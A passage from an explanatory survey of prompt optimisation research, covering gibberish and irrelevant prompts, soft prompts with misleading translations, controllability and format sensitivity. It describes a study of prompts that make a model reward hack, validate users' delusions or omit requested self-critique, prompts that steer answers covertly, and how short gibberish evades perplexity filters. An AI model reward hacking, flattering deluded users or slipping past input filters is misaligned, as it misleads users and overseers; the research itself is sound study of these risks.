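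PromptQuine reduces this problem by working on about 30 prompts at once. Only the newest shortened copies can enter the next round, so an early success cannot dominate the search. At the end, the program retests the most promising prompts on the 200 examples. A normal run tries up to 10,000 prompts.

The table shows average accuracy on six classification datasets covering reviews, news and question topics, subjective language and inference. The last column gives the results for Promptbreeder, a search in which GPT-4o writes and revises instructions in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues placed these instructions before the same kind of solved examples.

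| Model | Type | Original examples | PromptQuine | Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 49.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-2 | Base | 41.0 | 58.6 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Base | 68.3 | 75.9 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | Base | 68.3 | 78.7 | 75.6 |
| Gemma-7B-It | Instruction-tuned | 61.5 | 72.2 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 72.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |

The gains for Llama-3-70B-Instruct varied widely between tasks. Its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 75.6% on the inference dataset SNLI, but only from 97.1% to 97.9% on film reviews. TAPruning also raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 68.0% to 77.1%. It did not help on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of practical common sense.

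These results show that even large instruction-tuned models do not need grammatical examples. They do not show that bad grammar improves the prompts, because nobody had tuned the original examples on labelled data.

One comparison suggests that how much of a prompt is deleted matters little. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAPruning removed 60% of the prompt and averaged 74.8% accuracy. A greedier method, which made the single best deletion at each step, removed just 9% and averaged 75.3%. If models preferred ungrammatical prompts, we would expect the more heavily pruned ones to do better.

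The deletions also affected only the solved examples. The review or question the model had to classify was still in normal English, so the model could have used the grammar there.

Many of the shortened prompts kept label words such as "great" and "terrible". When Wang and colleagues removed these words from the finished prompts, accuracy dropped slightly on average. It dropped much further when they removed the whole answer part of each example. Yet the label words do not always need to make sense. With randomly chosen label words, the original prompts did little better than guessing, but some shortened prompts for a 70-billion-parameter model worked almost as well as prompts with sensible labels, a result for which Wang and colleagues have no explanation.

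### Can models learn any grammar equally well?

Noam Chomsky and other linguists have argued that language models cannot distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones. If so, a model might learn English grammar as just another arbitrary pattern. Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered versions of the same English text. They shuffled the words, reversed all or part of each sentence, or moved grammatical markers to unnatural places.

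GPT-2 learned normal English best. Its perplexity was highest on sentences shuffled at random, lower when a fixed rule determined the shuffle, and lower still when words moved only within small groups. Its perplexity on the reversed languages was much closer to its perplexity on normal English.

The result for random shuffling is weak evidence of a preference for natural grammar, because no learner can predict a random order. Ten different tokens can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so a random shuffle can add up to 21.8 bits of uncertainty, or 2.2 bits per token. This alone could multiply perplexity by about 4.5. Fixed shuffles are fairer evidence because they are reversible and so add no randomness. A perfect learner could predict the shuffled text as well as the original.

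The second experiment used a grammatical rule. In the control language, a marker right after each verb showed whether it was singular or plural, as in "He clean S his very messy books". In the two unnatural languages, the marker came four tokens or four words later. Kallini and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the marker using surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the marker)

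A marker with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. Surprisal was lowest in the control language throughout training. The models learned the counting rules, but less well than the control language.

To see how the models chose the marker, Kallini and colleagues gave them the start of a sentence with a singular subject and replaced some of the activations with those from the plural version. If this made the plural marker more likely, the replaced activations must have carried the information about number. That information was at the subject in the early layers and had moved to the last token before the marker in later layers. Changing only the grammatical feature of number changes the output, which is direct evidence that the models use it.

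Critics dispute what the study shows about human language. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) notes that models learned several impossible languages easily and found the random shuffle hardest. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) cites a reply by Hunter, who objects in its title that Kallini and colleagues never compare impossible languages with ones based on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. Placing a marker directly after the verb is also a rule about position, so the experiment does not test whether GPT-2 prefers rules that depend on phrases.

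Both objections concern whether models learn language as children do, so they do not undermine the narrower finding that a small base model learned to make a verb's marker agree with its subject.

### When a sentence pattern becomes a shortcut

Models can also use grammar in ways people would not expect. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether a sentence's pattern of word types, such as nouns and verbs, can affect a model's answer separately from the sentence's meaning. In their opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but makes no sense.

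For a controlled test, they trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements linking pairs such as a place and its country. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. The table shows how accurately the instruction-tuned versions completed statements in the pattern learned for each type of fact and in a changed version of that pattern.

| Version of the statement | Same pattern? | Same meaning? | 1B | 7B | 13B |
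|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Yes | Yes | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Synonyms | Yes | Yes | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Antonyms | Yes | No | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Paraphrase | No | Yes | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Random words of the same types | Yes | No | 24% | 22% | 13% |

The smallest model did much better on prompts that kept the pattern and reversed the meaning than on prompts that kept the meaning and changed the pattern. The gap was smaller in the larger models. When Shaib and colleagues used the original wording from a different type of fact, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%.

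The pattern was not enough by itself, because accuracy was low when the words were random but of the right types. The "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is not typical of the controlled test. The training also encouraged the models to rely on the pattern. Shaib and colleagues used neutral phrases such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" to avoid giving away the type of fact. This left the sentence pattern and its associated wording as the main clues to whether the answer should be, for example, a country or a genre. A person trained on these statements might have learned the same shortcut.

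Shaib and colleagues then looked for the effect in existing models, using instruction templates from a public training dataset. On a test of sentiment in tweets, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms fell from 69% for familiar combinations of template and input to 36% for unfamiliar ones. The accuracy of OLMo-2-7B, the only model known to have been trained on this data, fell from 85% to 48%.

These drops are harder to interpret than those in the controlled test. Shaib and colleagues could not see which combinations each model had learned, so they counted a combination as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording. A model that fails with the original wording, for whatever reason, will probably also fail with synonyms, so some drop was inevitable. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy also fell by 35 points with paraphrases, almost as much as with synonyms, although paraphrases do not keep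 the sentence pattern. Both drops could have occurred because some combinations are harder than others.

### Which parts of human-like language use do models share?

The best-supported similarity is that models use the meanings of words. Replacing words with random ones ruins a prompt far more reliably than shuffling or deleting them, in both old masked models and recent reasoning models. Answer words also affect the output in the direction their meaning suggests, with a few unexplained exceptions.

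There is good evidence that base models, even one as small as GPT-2, learn some grammar and use it to predict text. How much they use it depends on the task. If the words alone are enough to find the answer, a model may ignore their order, and people skimming a familiar form may do something similar. People also make mistakes when reading, and *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) found that they did worse than GPT-4 on a test of sentence comprehension when they could not easily reread the text.

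Models differ most clearly from people when an instruction asks for one task but another seems more natural. People usually do the requested task, whereas early instruction-tuned models and recent small ones often do the more familiar one. Larger models do better, and GPT-4 was already closer to people in 2023. Gibberish prompts have little bearing on this difference, because it appears only when a readable instruction conflicts with what the model would do by default.

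A more direct test of grammar would use many pairs of instructions like the two about "pain", in which the same words appear in a different order and the correct answer changes. None of the experiments above did this systematically with ordinary requests to a large chat model.

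## Does a readable prompt show what it does to the model?

A person can read "Name two ways to aerate soil" and predict roughly how a model will respond, but can't do this with a gibberish prompt. When a search returns readable text, people can use it to predict the model's response only if the prompt's wording matches its effect. Webson and Pavlick's irrelevant templates often worked as well as proper instructions, which suggests that the two may not match. Other researchers have since deliberately searched for prompts whose wording and effect differ.

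### Soft prompts that translate into the wrong text

*Prompt Waywardness* tests whether translating a soft prompt into its nearest tokens gives any indication of the task. The researchers chose a text in advance, then trained a soft prompt to solve an unrelated task while staying close to that text:

cost = task loss + 0.01 × distance from the chosen text

The distance is the squared distance between each vector and the embedding of the matching token in the text, averaged over all positions. A weight above 0.01 keeps the vectors closer to the text but lowers accuracy.

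The model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. The researchers used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile. Each soft prompt started as the embedding of its text, so training only had to keep it close to that starting point. The table compares these prompts with ordinary soft prompts of the same length. Overlap measures how many words the translation shares with the chosen text, and 100 means all the words match.

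| Dataset | Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, prompt tied to a text | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| AG's News | News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subj | Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| TREC | Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

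One soft prompt for rating film reviews translated exactly into a line of computer code that keeps a number within a range. Its accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as an ordinary soft prompt's. The researchers also made soft prompts translate into either correct descriptions of their tasks or irrelevant texts. Both lowered accuracy by about 1.5% on average, so a translation that described the task correctly did not indicate a better prompt.

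This is possible because many different vectors have the same nearest token. Suppose embeddings have only two entries, and "film" is (1, 0) and "sheep" is (0, 1). The researchers chose the token with the highest dot product, so both (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.5) would translate to "film". But the model receives different numbers, and its later layers can turn a small difference into a different answer. Larger models lost less accuracy, with a drop of 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest. Very short prompts were harder to disguise, and with four tokens the overlap stayed below 60.

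Some slightly inaccurate translations did reveal the task. In a prompt for rating reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. A strange word in a translation may therefore be a clue to what the prompt does, but the absence of strange words doesn't prove anything about it. The researchers warn that a company could sell a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and show customers a harmless translation, even though the prompt discriminates against a minority group.

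However, the model receives only the vectors, and the translation discards most of the information in them. When a prompt is made of tokens, a person reads the same text that the model receives. If its wording is misleading, the reason must be how the model responds to the words.

### Searching for irrelevant prompts

*Spurious Prompts* looks for readable text prompts that improve a model's answers without mentioning the task. The search works as follows:

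1. Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, writes 24 prompts. Its instructions are to avoid the subject of the task and any advice on getting the right answer, but to include a rule about how to present the final answer.
2. A filter rejects prompts that contain banned words. For maths problems, these include "calculate", "number" and "equation".
3. The program tries each prompt on training questions and keeps the five with the highest accuracy.
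4. Qwen3.5-27B rewrites these five into 24 new prompts, which go through the same filter and test. This step runs three times, mostly on fresh questions.
5. The program compares the best prompts on separate validation questions, and the winner goes to the final test.

In one winning prompt for school maths problems, the model plays an archivist who burns a scroll "until only one symbol survives the flames". The prompt ends with an instruction to write "Final answer:" followed by the surviving shape.

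The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, which cover maths, medicine, science, general knowledge and murder mysteries. PromptWizard is an optimiser that writes a relevant prompt for each benchmark. Zero-shot chain of thought, a standard request to reason step by step, is one of seven general-purpose prompts in the comparison.

| Model | Spurious prompts | PromptWizard | Zero-shot chain of thought | Best general-purpose prompt |
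|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7 | 39.6 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7 | 34.1 | 35.9 | 37.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.8 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 59.8 | 60.1 |

Spurious prompts had the highest average only on Qwen3.5-27B. On each of the other models, at least one ordinary method did slightly better, though it is still surprising that prompts about burning scrolls came close.

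The prompts mostly transferred poorly to other models and tasks. OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of the problems in GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, with the prompt found for it. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 37.8% with that prompt and 53.2% with its own. OLMo-3-7B solved only 14.2% of GSM8K with its prompt for medical questions. This may be because the medical questions are multiple choice, so their prompt probably requires an option letter, and a maths problem has no options.

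### Are the prompts really irrelevant?

To check that the prompts were unrelated to the tasks, the researchers compared the prompts' embeddings with those of the task descriptions. Spurious prompts were about as dissimilar to the descriptions as random text, such as a note about restoring a lighthouse lens.

This check and the word filter both test subject matter, so a metaphor can pass them while still describing the task. The prompt for GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, reads in part "Four tiles fall into the tray, but only one fits the empty slot." A person reading it above a four-option question would probably take the tiles to be the options. The researchers describe a similar prompt, about filing one of four catalogue cards, as a reframing of the four answers.

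They also searched for a single prompt that would work on all seven benchmarks. The one for Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.3, the same as the separate prompts. It contains no story and tells the model to remove "all conversational elements, context, and justification" and give only the answer. It doesn't mention maths or medicine, but it describes fairly accurately how the model should respond.

A few prompts are much harder to connect with their tasks. For competition maths problems, the best prompt for Qwen3.5-0.8B describes a lighthouse keeper watching a sea of liquid mercury and asks for the colour of the last reflection. With prompts found in this way, the model solved 24.7% of the problems, compared with 20% with chain-of-thought prompting.

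### Steering a model without stating the goal

The researchers also searched for prompts that would make a model always choose option A, the first answer. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B chose A 99.7% of the time with a spurious prompt and 92.2% of the time with the direct command "Always pick the first answer". On OpenBookQA, a set of easier science questions, Llama-3.2-1B chose A 81.5% of the time with a spurious prompt and 35.2% with the direct command.

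The wording of these prompts reveals their effect. One casts the model as the "Sentinel of the First Breath" and adds that, in a sequence of options, "the first one is the only presence felt". The generator's instructions asked for such hints. Another prompt, meant to produce wrong answers, describes the option that fits a tapestry perfectly as a false seam and asks for the one that feels like a mistake. Qwen3.5-27B normally answers about 96% of OpenBookQA correctly, but got 81% wrong with a spurious prompt of this type. It got 92% wrong when directly told to choose the most incorrect answer.

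The method worked less well when the hint was obscure. To get prime numbers as answers to maths problems, one prompt asks for an ending that cannot "be arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces". Qwen3.5-27B gave a prime number 15.4% of the time with a spurious prompt and 65.7% with a direct command. The smaller models gave primes about 13% to 17% of the time with either kind of prompt, which may be how often the answers are prime anyway. If the stories worked for reasons unrelated to their meaning, the effect would be unlikely to depend so much on how easy the hint is to understand.

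### Replacing the story with gibberish

To test whether the stories mattered, the researchers asked the generator for prompts made mostly of invented strings such as "n%r'1z". These near-gibberish prompts still contained a little English, mainly about how to answer. The table below compares them with readable spurious prompts on GPQA.

| Model | Accuracy, readable | Accuracy, near-gibberish | Chose A, readable | Chose A, near-gibberish |
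|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 32.2% | 29.3% | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.9% | 29.3% | 63.9% | 38.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 33.3% | 35.6% | 69.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.4% | 55.2% | 99.7% | 56.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B was as accurate with near-gibberish prompts as with readable ones, so the story about tiles did not measurably improve accuracy. The results for the other three models are weak evidence because their accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

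The English left in the accuracy prompt includes "Pick the mark", "No extra text", "One char" and "Do not write more". Together, these phrases form a readable instruction to give one letter and stop. The prompt for choosing option A also kept phrases such as "Letter only" and "No prose", but had no English phrase suggesting the first option. This may explain why the near-gibberish could get the model to answer briefly but not to always choose A.

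Gibberish can steer a model towards a very specific output, so the researchers go too far in concluding that this "strictly requires a coherent natural language narrative". Melamed and colleagues' evil twins are gibberish prompts that lead to quite specific responses, and other searches have found ten-token strings that reproduce a continuation word for word. Those searches tested enormous numbers of token swaps against the exact target output. In this experiment, a language model wrote a few dozen candidates with no information about which invented strings would favour A, so the result shows the limits of that method.

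### Other explanations for the higher accuracy

Every spurious prompt contains a rule about presenting the answer, which could raise scores by making answers easier for the program to find. The researchers controlled for this in the steering tests by adding the same "Final answer:" rule to the direct commands. They also tested the catalogue-card prompt, which they had found for Qwen3.5-0.8B on murder mysteries, piece by piece. With the format rule alone, the model scored close to chance. Adding the role, the duty to file one card and the tone of voice helped substantially, and a list of prohibitions gave the largest gain. For this model and task, at least, the format rule does not fully explain the improvement.

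A more serious problem is that the experiments cut off each response after 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. A model that reasons step by step about a hard question can easily write more than that, and it scores nothing if it hasn't reached its answer by then. Many of the spurious prompts include instructions to be brief or not to explain the answer, which would help the model finish in time.

The results on Qwen3.5-27B mostly fit this explanation. Spurious prompts beat chain of thought by 25 points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, and by 21 points on GPQA, but made no difference on the easier OpenBookQA. On GSM8K, a prompt to recall similar problems before answering scored only 47.3%, compared with 83.1% for chain of thought and 91.2% for the universal prompt that bans explanation. The result on competition maths fits less well, because the prompt asks for a story about a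 scribe and does not ask for brevity, yet spurious prompts still scored 46% against 33% for chain of thought.

The researchers did not test this explanation. They found that PromptWizard's prompts were nearly three times as long, but the explanation concerns the length of the responses. Raising the limit, or counting how many responses were cut off, would answer much of the question. If brevity explains most of the gain, the wording of these prompts is less misleading than it looks, because they usually include an instruction to be brief in plain English.

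Some of the test sets are also small. For benchmarks without separate training questions, the researchers kept only 20% of the questions for the final test. This leaves 100 competition maths problems, and the reported percentages imply about 90 questions for GPQA and 50 for the murder mysteries. With 90 questions and about half the answers right, the standard error is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 90) ≈ 0.053, or about 5 percentage points

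The difference between 54.4% and 55.2% in the gibberish test amounts to less than one question. But small test sets cannot explain the gains on GSM8K and the medical questions, because both have official test sets of more than 1,000 questions.

Choosing the best of nearly 100 prompts can also inflate a score. The researchers partly addressed this by using separate questions for the search, the selection and the final test, so the winning prompts did not benefit from luck on the test questions. The comparison with the general-purpose prompts is still uneven, because nobody had selected those from a large set. PromptWizard is a fairer comparison, and against it the lead on Qwen3.5-27B falls from 13 points to 5. It would also help to know how well an average irrelevant prompt does before any selection.

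### Prompts that describe what they do

Biddulph and Carroll make the case for reading optimised prompts. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the way its output is scored. They deliberately built flaws into three settings and used GEPA, in which a language model revises the prompt after seeing the results, to find prompts that scored well:

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer. On those questions, the reward goes to the hinted answer.
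- **Targeted Sycophancy** uses messages from simulated users who hold a delusional belief. The reward favours agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, and correcting those who are sceptical.
- **Word Chain** asks the model to link two words through common phrases and then criticise its own answer. Because the grader reads the criticism, the model can score higher by leaving it out.

The table shows results for the best prompts GEPA found for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The hacking rate is how often the model exploited the flaw when it could. The intended reward is what Biddulph and Carroll would have wanted to optimise. Both rewards in the table run from 0 to 1.

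| Setting | Hacking rate | Flawed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, six types of hint | 94–100% | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 92% | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Word Chain | 92% | 0.63 | 0.24 |

These prompts all state the exploit openly. One for Hinted MMLU tells the model to pick any option marked with a black square and adds that this "overrides all facts, logic, and Question text". The one for Targeted Sycophancy sorts users into believers and sceptics and gives instructions for "validating" the believers.

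For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same model by reinforcement learning on the same flawed rewards. For each response that exploited a flaw, another model judged whether the prompt, or the trained model's written reasoning, stated the exploit. Among models that often exploited the flaws, the prompts stated the exploit more consistently than the written reasoning did in all three settings. Two people who labelled a sample by the same rules agreed with the AI judgements 88% of the time.

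The size of the gap depends partly on the judge. For the sycophancy models that hacked most after reinforcement learning, the original judge found the exploit in 45% of cases. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that this would rise to about 75% with Claude Opus 5 as the judge. They also chose exploits simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, which made the exploits less likely to appear in the reasoning.

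In three of the four versions of GEPA, the instructions told the optimising model to write reward-hacking strategies into the prompt, so it is not surprising that they appeared there. Without that request, GEPA still stated the exploit almost as often in Hinted MMLU, but in the other two settings it rarely found the exploit at all. Only one Word Chain run without that request led to frequent hacking. Its prompts stated the exploit in 32% of cases, compared with 93% when GEPA had been told to look for exploits and 1% for the reasoning of the models trained by reinforcement learning. The prompts still stated the exploit more often than the reasoning did, but one run is too little to show how openly an optimiser describes an exploit when nobody has asked it to.

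### Removing the bad instructions

If a passage in a prompt causes a behaviour, deleting the passage should reduce that behaviour. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the instructions that described the exploit and keep the rest. In Word Chain, the average hacking rate fell from 47% to 25%, and the intended reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49. This is better evidence than reading the prompt alone, because it shows the deleted text affected the model.

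A readable instruction can look harmless to someone who doesn't know the rest of the task. The editor had a description of the exploit to look for. When it was instead told only to remove strategies that exploited a flaw in the scoring, it did about as well in Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy, but the hacking rate in Word Chain stayed at 43%. The editor did not recognise "Do NOT include critique" as a problem because it did not know that users were asking for criticism.

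Some of the text left after editing also encouraged hacking indirectly. One prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the answer from a fake grading script more often. Another told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the model then supported users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would find such phrases suspicious. They are probably right about these examples, though they had already seen what the phrases did.

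### Instructions with no effect

A readable prompt can also describe behaviour it doesn't produce. In Hinted MMLU, 30 of the 56 GEPA prompts that led to little hacking contained an instruction to hack. Most of these 30 told the model to repeat an answer from earlier in the conversation, while the user's message told it not to rely on that answer. The model often obeyed the user. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the user's instruction in one test, the average reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

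Other instructions have no effect because the model doesn't need them. Biddulph and Carroll shortened GEPA's prompts by deleting pieces and measuring the reward each time. The best Word Chain prompt went from 1,787 characters to 663, and its reward rose from 0.63 to 0.65. In all three settings, they could remove more than half of a prompt while keeping the description of the exploit and at least 95% of the reward. GEPA's prompts therefore contain unnecessary text, as many gibberish prompts do. Such text is easier to miss in a readable prompt, since a useless sentence can look as sensible as a useful one.

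An optimised prompt may also leave out behaviour that the model already shows. In an early version of Word Chain, Qwen3-30B-A3B rarely criticised its own work whatever the prompt, so GEPA did not need to add an instruction against doing so. Someone reading only the prompt would not have known that the model was exploiting the flaw.

Finally, the optimiser can be wrong about what would help. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for GSM8K, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. GEPA bases its revisions on a language model's guesses about why earlier answers failed, so a clear sentence in the final prompt may record a bad guess.

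### When is the wording evidence?

GEPA and the search for spurious prompts both use a language model to write candidate prompts and keep the ones that score best, but neither score measures whether the wording matches the effect. The methods differ mainly in what the writing model is told to do. In GEPA it has to write helpful instructions, which is usually easiest to do by describing the behaviour that earns the reward, while in the search for spurious prompts it has to avoid describing that behaviour. How informative the wording is therefore depends on how the prompt was made, which may not be clear from the finished prompt.

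A prompt's wording is good evidence of what it does to the model when the writer was trying to describe the behaviour and the effect is too specific to have come from something more general, such as a shorter answer. If a prompt tells the model to choose any option with a black square and the model does so, there is little doubt that the instruction was the cause. The wording is weaker evidence when the effect is just higher accuracy, because many things can raise accuracy. If a prompt contains both a story about a scroll and a line about keeping the answer short, people may attribute the improvement to the story when the line caused it.

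Deleting a passage can show whether it matters, but not why. To test whether its meaning matters, researchers could replace it with a paraphrase, and then with a passage of the same length and format that means something else. If a prompt about a beekeeper worked as well as one about burning scrolls, neither story would explain the result. The full set of spurious prompts gives weak evidence that the stories' content doesn't explain their effect, since the best-performing stories differ widely from model to model.

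None of these experiments measured whether people can predict a prompt's effect by reading it. The people who checked the AI judges in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments already had a definition of the exploit. A direct test would be to show readers an optimised prompt with no other information and ask them what the model will do. Most would probably guess that the "Sentinel of the First Breath" favours the first option, but probably none would guess that a story about a scribe helps with competition maths.

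## How far can a prompt be trusted to control a model?

A search can often find a prompt that works on the examples it was scored on, but people who rely on a prompt also need the model to behave as intended on inputs that nobody has tried. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, offers a way to distinguish between these. It studies which results an operator can produce when they can influence a machine only through its inputs.

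### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied this idea to language models. The prompt is the control input, and the model also receives some text that the operator cannot change. An output is reachable if at least one prompt makes the model produce it. For prompts of at most k tokens, the reachable set for a fixed text x is:

R_k(x) = every output y that the model produces after some prompt of at most k tokens followed by x

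Bhargava and colleagues call a model k-ε controllable on a dataset of texts and target outputs if:

P(y is not in R_k(x)) ≤ ε

For example, if prompts of up to 10 tokens can reach 97% of the targets, the model is controllable on that dataset with k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

To measure this, they took Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens and chose a target token for each. They then searched for a prompt that, placed before the passage, made the target the most probable next token. The table shows how often they succeeded with prompts of at most 10 tokens.

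| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable next tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Any token, likely or not | 46.4% | – | – |

The first row is the least surprising, because the model often already gives the real next token a high probability. In the third row, the search found prompts for nearly half of the targets, including some that the model had originally ranked among the least likely. A target's original rank was also a poor predictor of how long a prompt it needed.

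These figures are lower bounds, since a search can miss a prompt that exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved that no prompt of a given length can make a single attention layer produce certain outputs, because the fixed text pulls the layer's output too far from the target. Longer prompts can overcome a stronger pull. The proof does not cover a whole model, which has many layers and other parts between them.

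Similar searches can also find strings that weaken a model's trained refusals.

Making a chosen token the most probable one is still much weaker than controlling a model's behaviour. Each prompt had to work for only one passage and one target token, and the experiment did not test what the model would write next. The target could also have been the most probable token by only a small margin. Later searches for evil twins reproduced whole continuations, but also needed a separate prompt for each one.

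### Getting the same result from different starting points

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard: an output is controllable if the user can reach it from all, or nearly all, starting points. For example, if a conversation can open in four ways and the user can get a five-word sentence on request after three of them, that length is controllable from 75% of starting points. The paper also measures calibration, which is how closely the output matches the request.

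In one experiment, researchers asked three small instruction-tuned models for a story at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. A separate model scored the story. If the score was wrong, the next message told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal, and gave the requested and actual scores. The researchers counted a model as fully controllable if it could reach every level, to within 0.1, from at least 90% of openings.

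None of the three models met this standard within five turns when the first request contained no examples. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B met it, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the target even though they received feedback on how far off they were. Larger Qwen models did better, but the 14-billion-parameter version still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for choosing levels at random.

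A formality of 0.4 is an odd request, and a person might disagree with the scoring model about what it means. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated on clearer requests, such as producing an even number or a string of a given length. The results also apply only to the wordings that Cheng and colleagues tried. They are good evidence that control depends on the task, but not that these models are hard to control in general.

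*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) argues that training cannot anticipate every situation a model will meet, so reliable behaviour needs a mechanism that checks and corrects the model as it runs. The same argument applies to a prompt written in advance. The overshooting in the formality experiment suggests that correcting the model may take more than a message in ordinary language.

Training may also be able to produce some behaviour that no single prompt can. In two of the three settings that Biddulph and Carroll used to study reward hacking, the prompted model never earned as much reward as the model trained by reinforcement learning, though GEPA may not have found the best prompts.

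### How much does formatting matter?

Readable prompts can be unreliable too, because small changes in layout sometimes have large effects. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied details such as capital letters, spacing, the numbering of options and the mark between a label like "Passage" and the text after it. They kept the words and the solved examples the same, and measured:

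spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

Across 53 tasks, with 10 random formats for each, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, which was tested with more formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the problem. A format that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another, so the choice of format could change which of two models looked better.

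Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A common method scores a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of the option labels as the next token. If the model was about to write "The correct answer is B", this method may record a different letter. Changing the format changes how the model begins its answer, so the score can change even when the model would choose the same option.

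Researchers tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and used another model to judge whether each answer was right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 under rigid scoring and 0.005 with the judge. With the judge, the average correlation between the rankings of four models under different templates also rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On maths problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent answers was about as stable as the judge, so the improvement does not depend on using a model to score.

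This probably explains a good part of the earlier result, because Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by comparing probabilities. However, the newer study used different tasks, models and templates, so it is not a direct rerun. Some sensitivity to the template also remains. When people marked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. Average accuracy can therefore stay almost constant while the answers to individual questions change.

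*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) still reports large effects: changing only the separator between solved examples shifted accuracy by up to 30 points. Rigid scoring can also be the right choice when another program has to read the model's output, because a correct answer in the wrong form may be useless to it.

### Flagging gibberish inputs

A company that runs a model may want to detect gibberish prompts before the model responds to them. The simplest method is to flag any input whose perplexity is above a threshold. Gibberish prompts should have high perplexity because their tokens rarely follow one another in ordinary text, and Melamed and colleagues found that many of the tokens are also rare individually.

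A short string can be hard to spot inside a long message. Suppose 10 tokens of gibberish have a perplexity of 100,000, and the 190 tokens around them have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity averages the logarithms, so for the whole message it is:

exp((10 × ln 100,000 + 190 × ln 20) / 200) ≈ 31

Gibberish within a longer ordinary text would look normal to a filter that measures perplexity over the whole text. Measuring perplexity over short stretches would reveal the gibberish, but would also flag more text that is harmless, such as part numbers, computer code and languages the model knows poorly. A search for prompts can also favour fluent text, as RLPrompt's restricted version did, and a perplexity filter would probably miss most of the prompts such a search finds.

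The second method is a probe on the model's activations, which can separate evil twins from ordinary prompts with high accuracy. It needs access to the model's internals and known gibberish prompts to learn from, and it might miss prompts found by a different kind of search. False alarms are a problem too. If one input in 10,000 is gibberish and a probe is right 99% of the time, it will flag about 100 ordinary inputs for every gibberish one.

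Both methods are designed to detect unusual text, not fluent prompts with hidden effects like those in *Spurious Prompts*. To find out what such a prompt does, someone has to test how it changes the output.

### Testing on examples the search has not used

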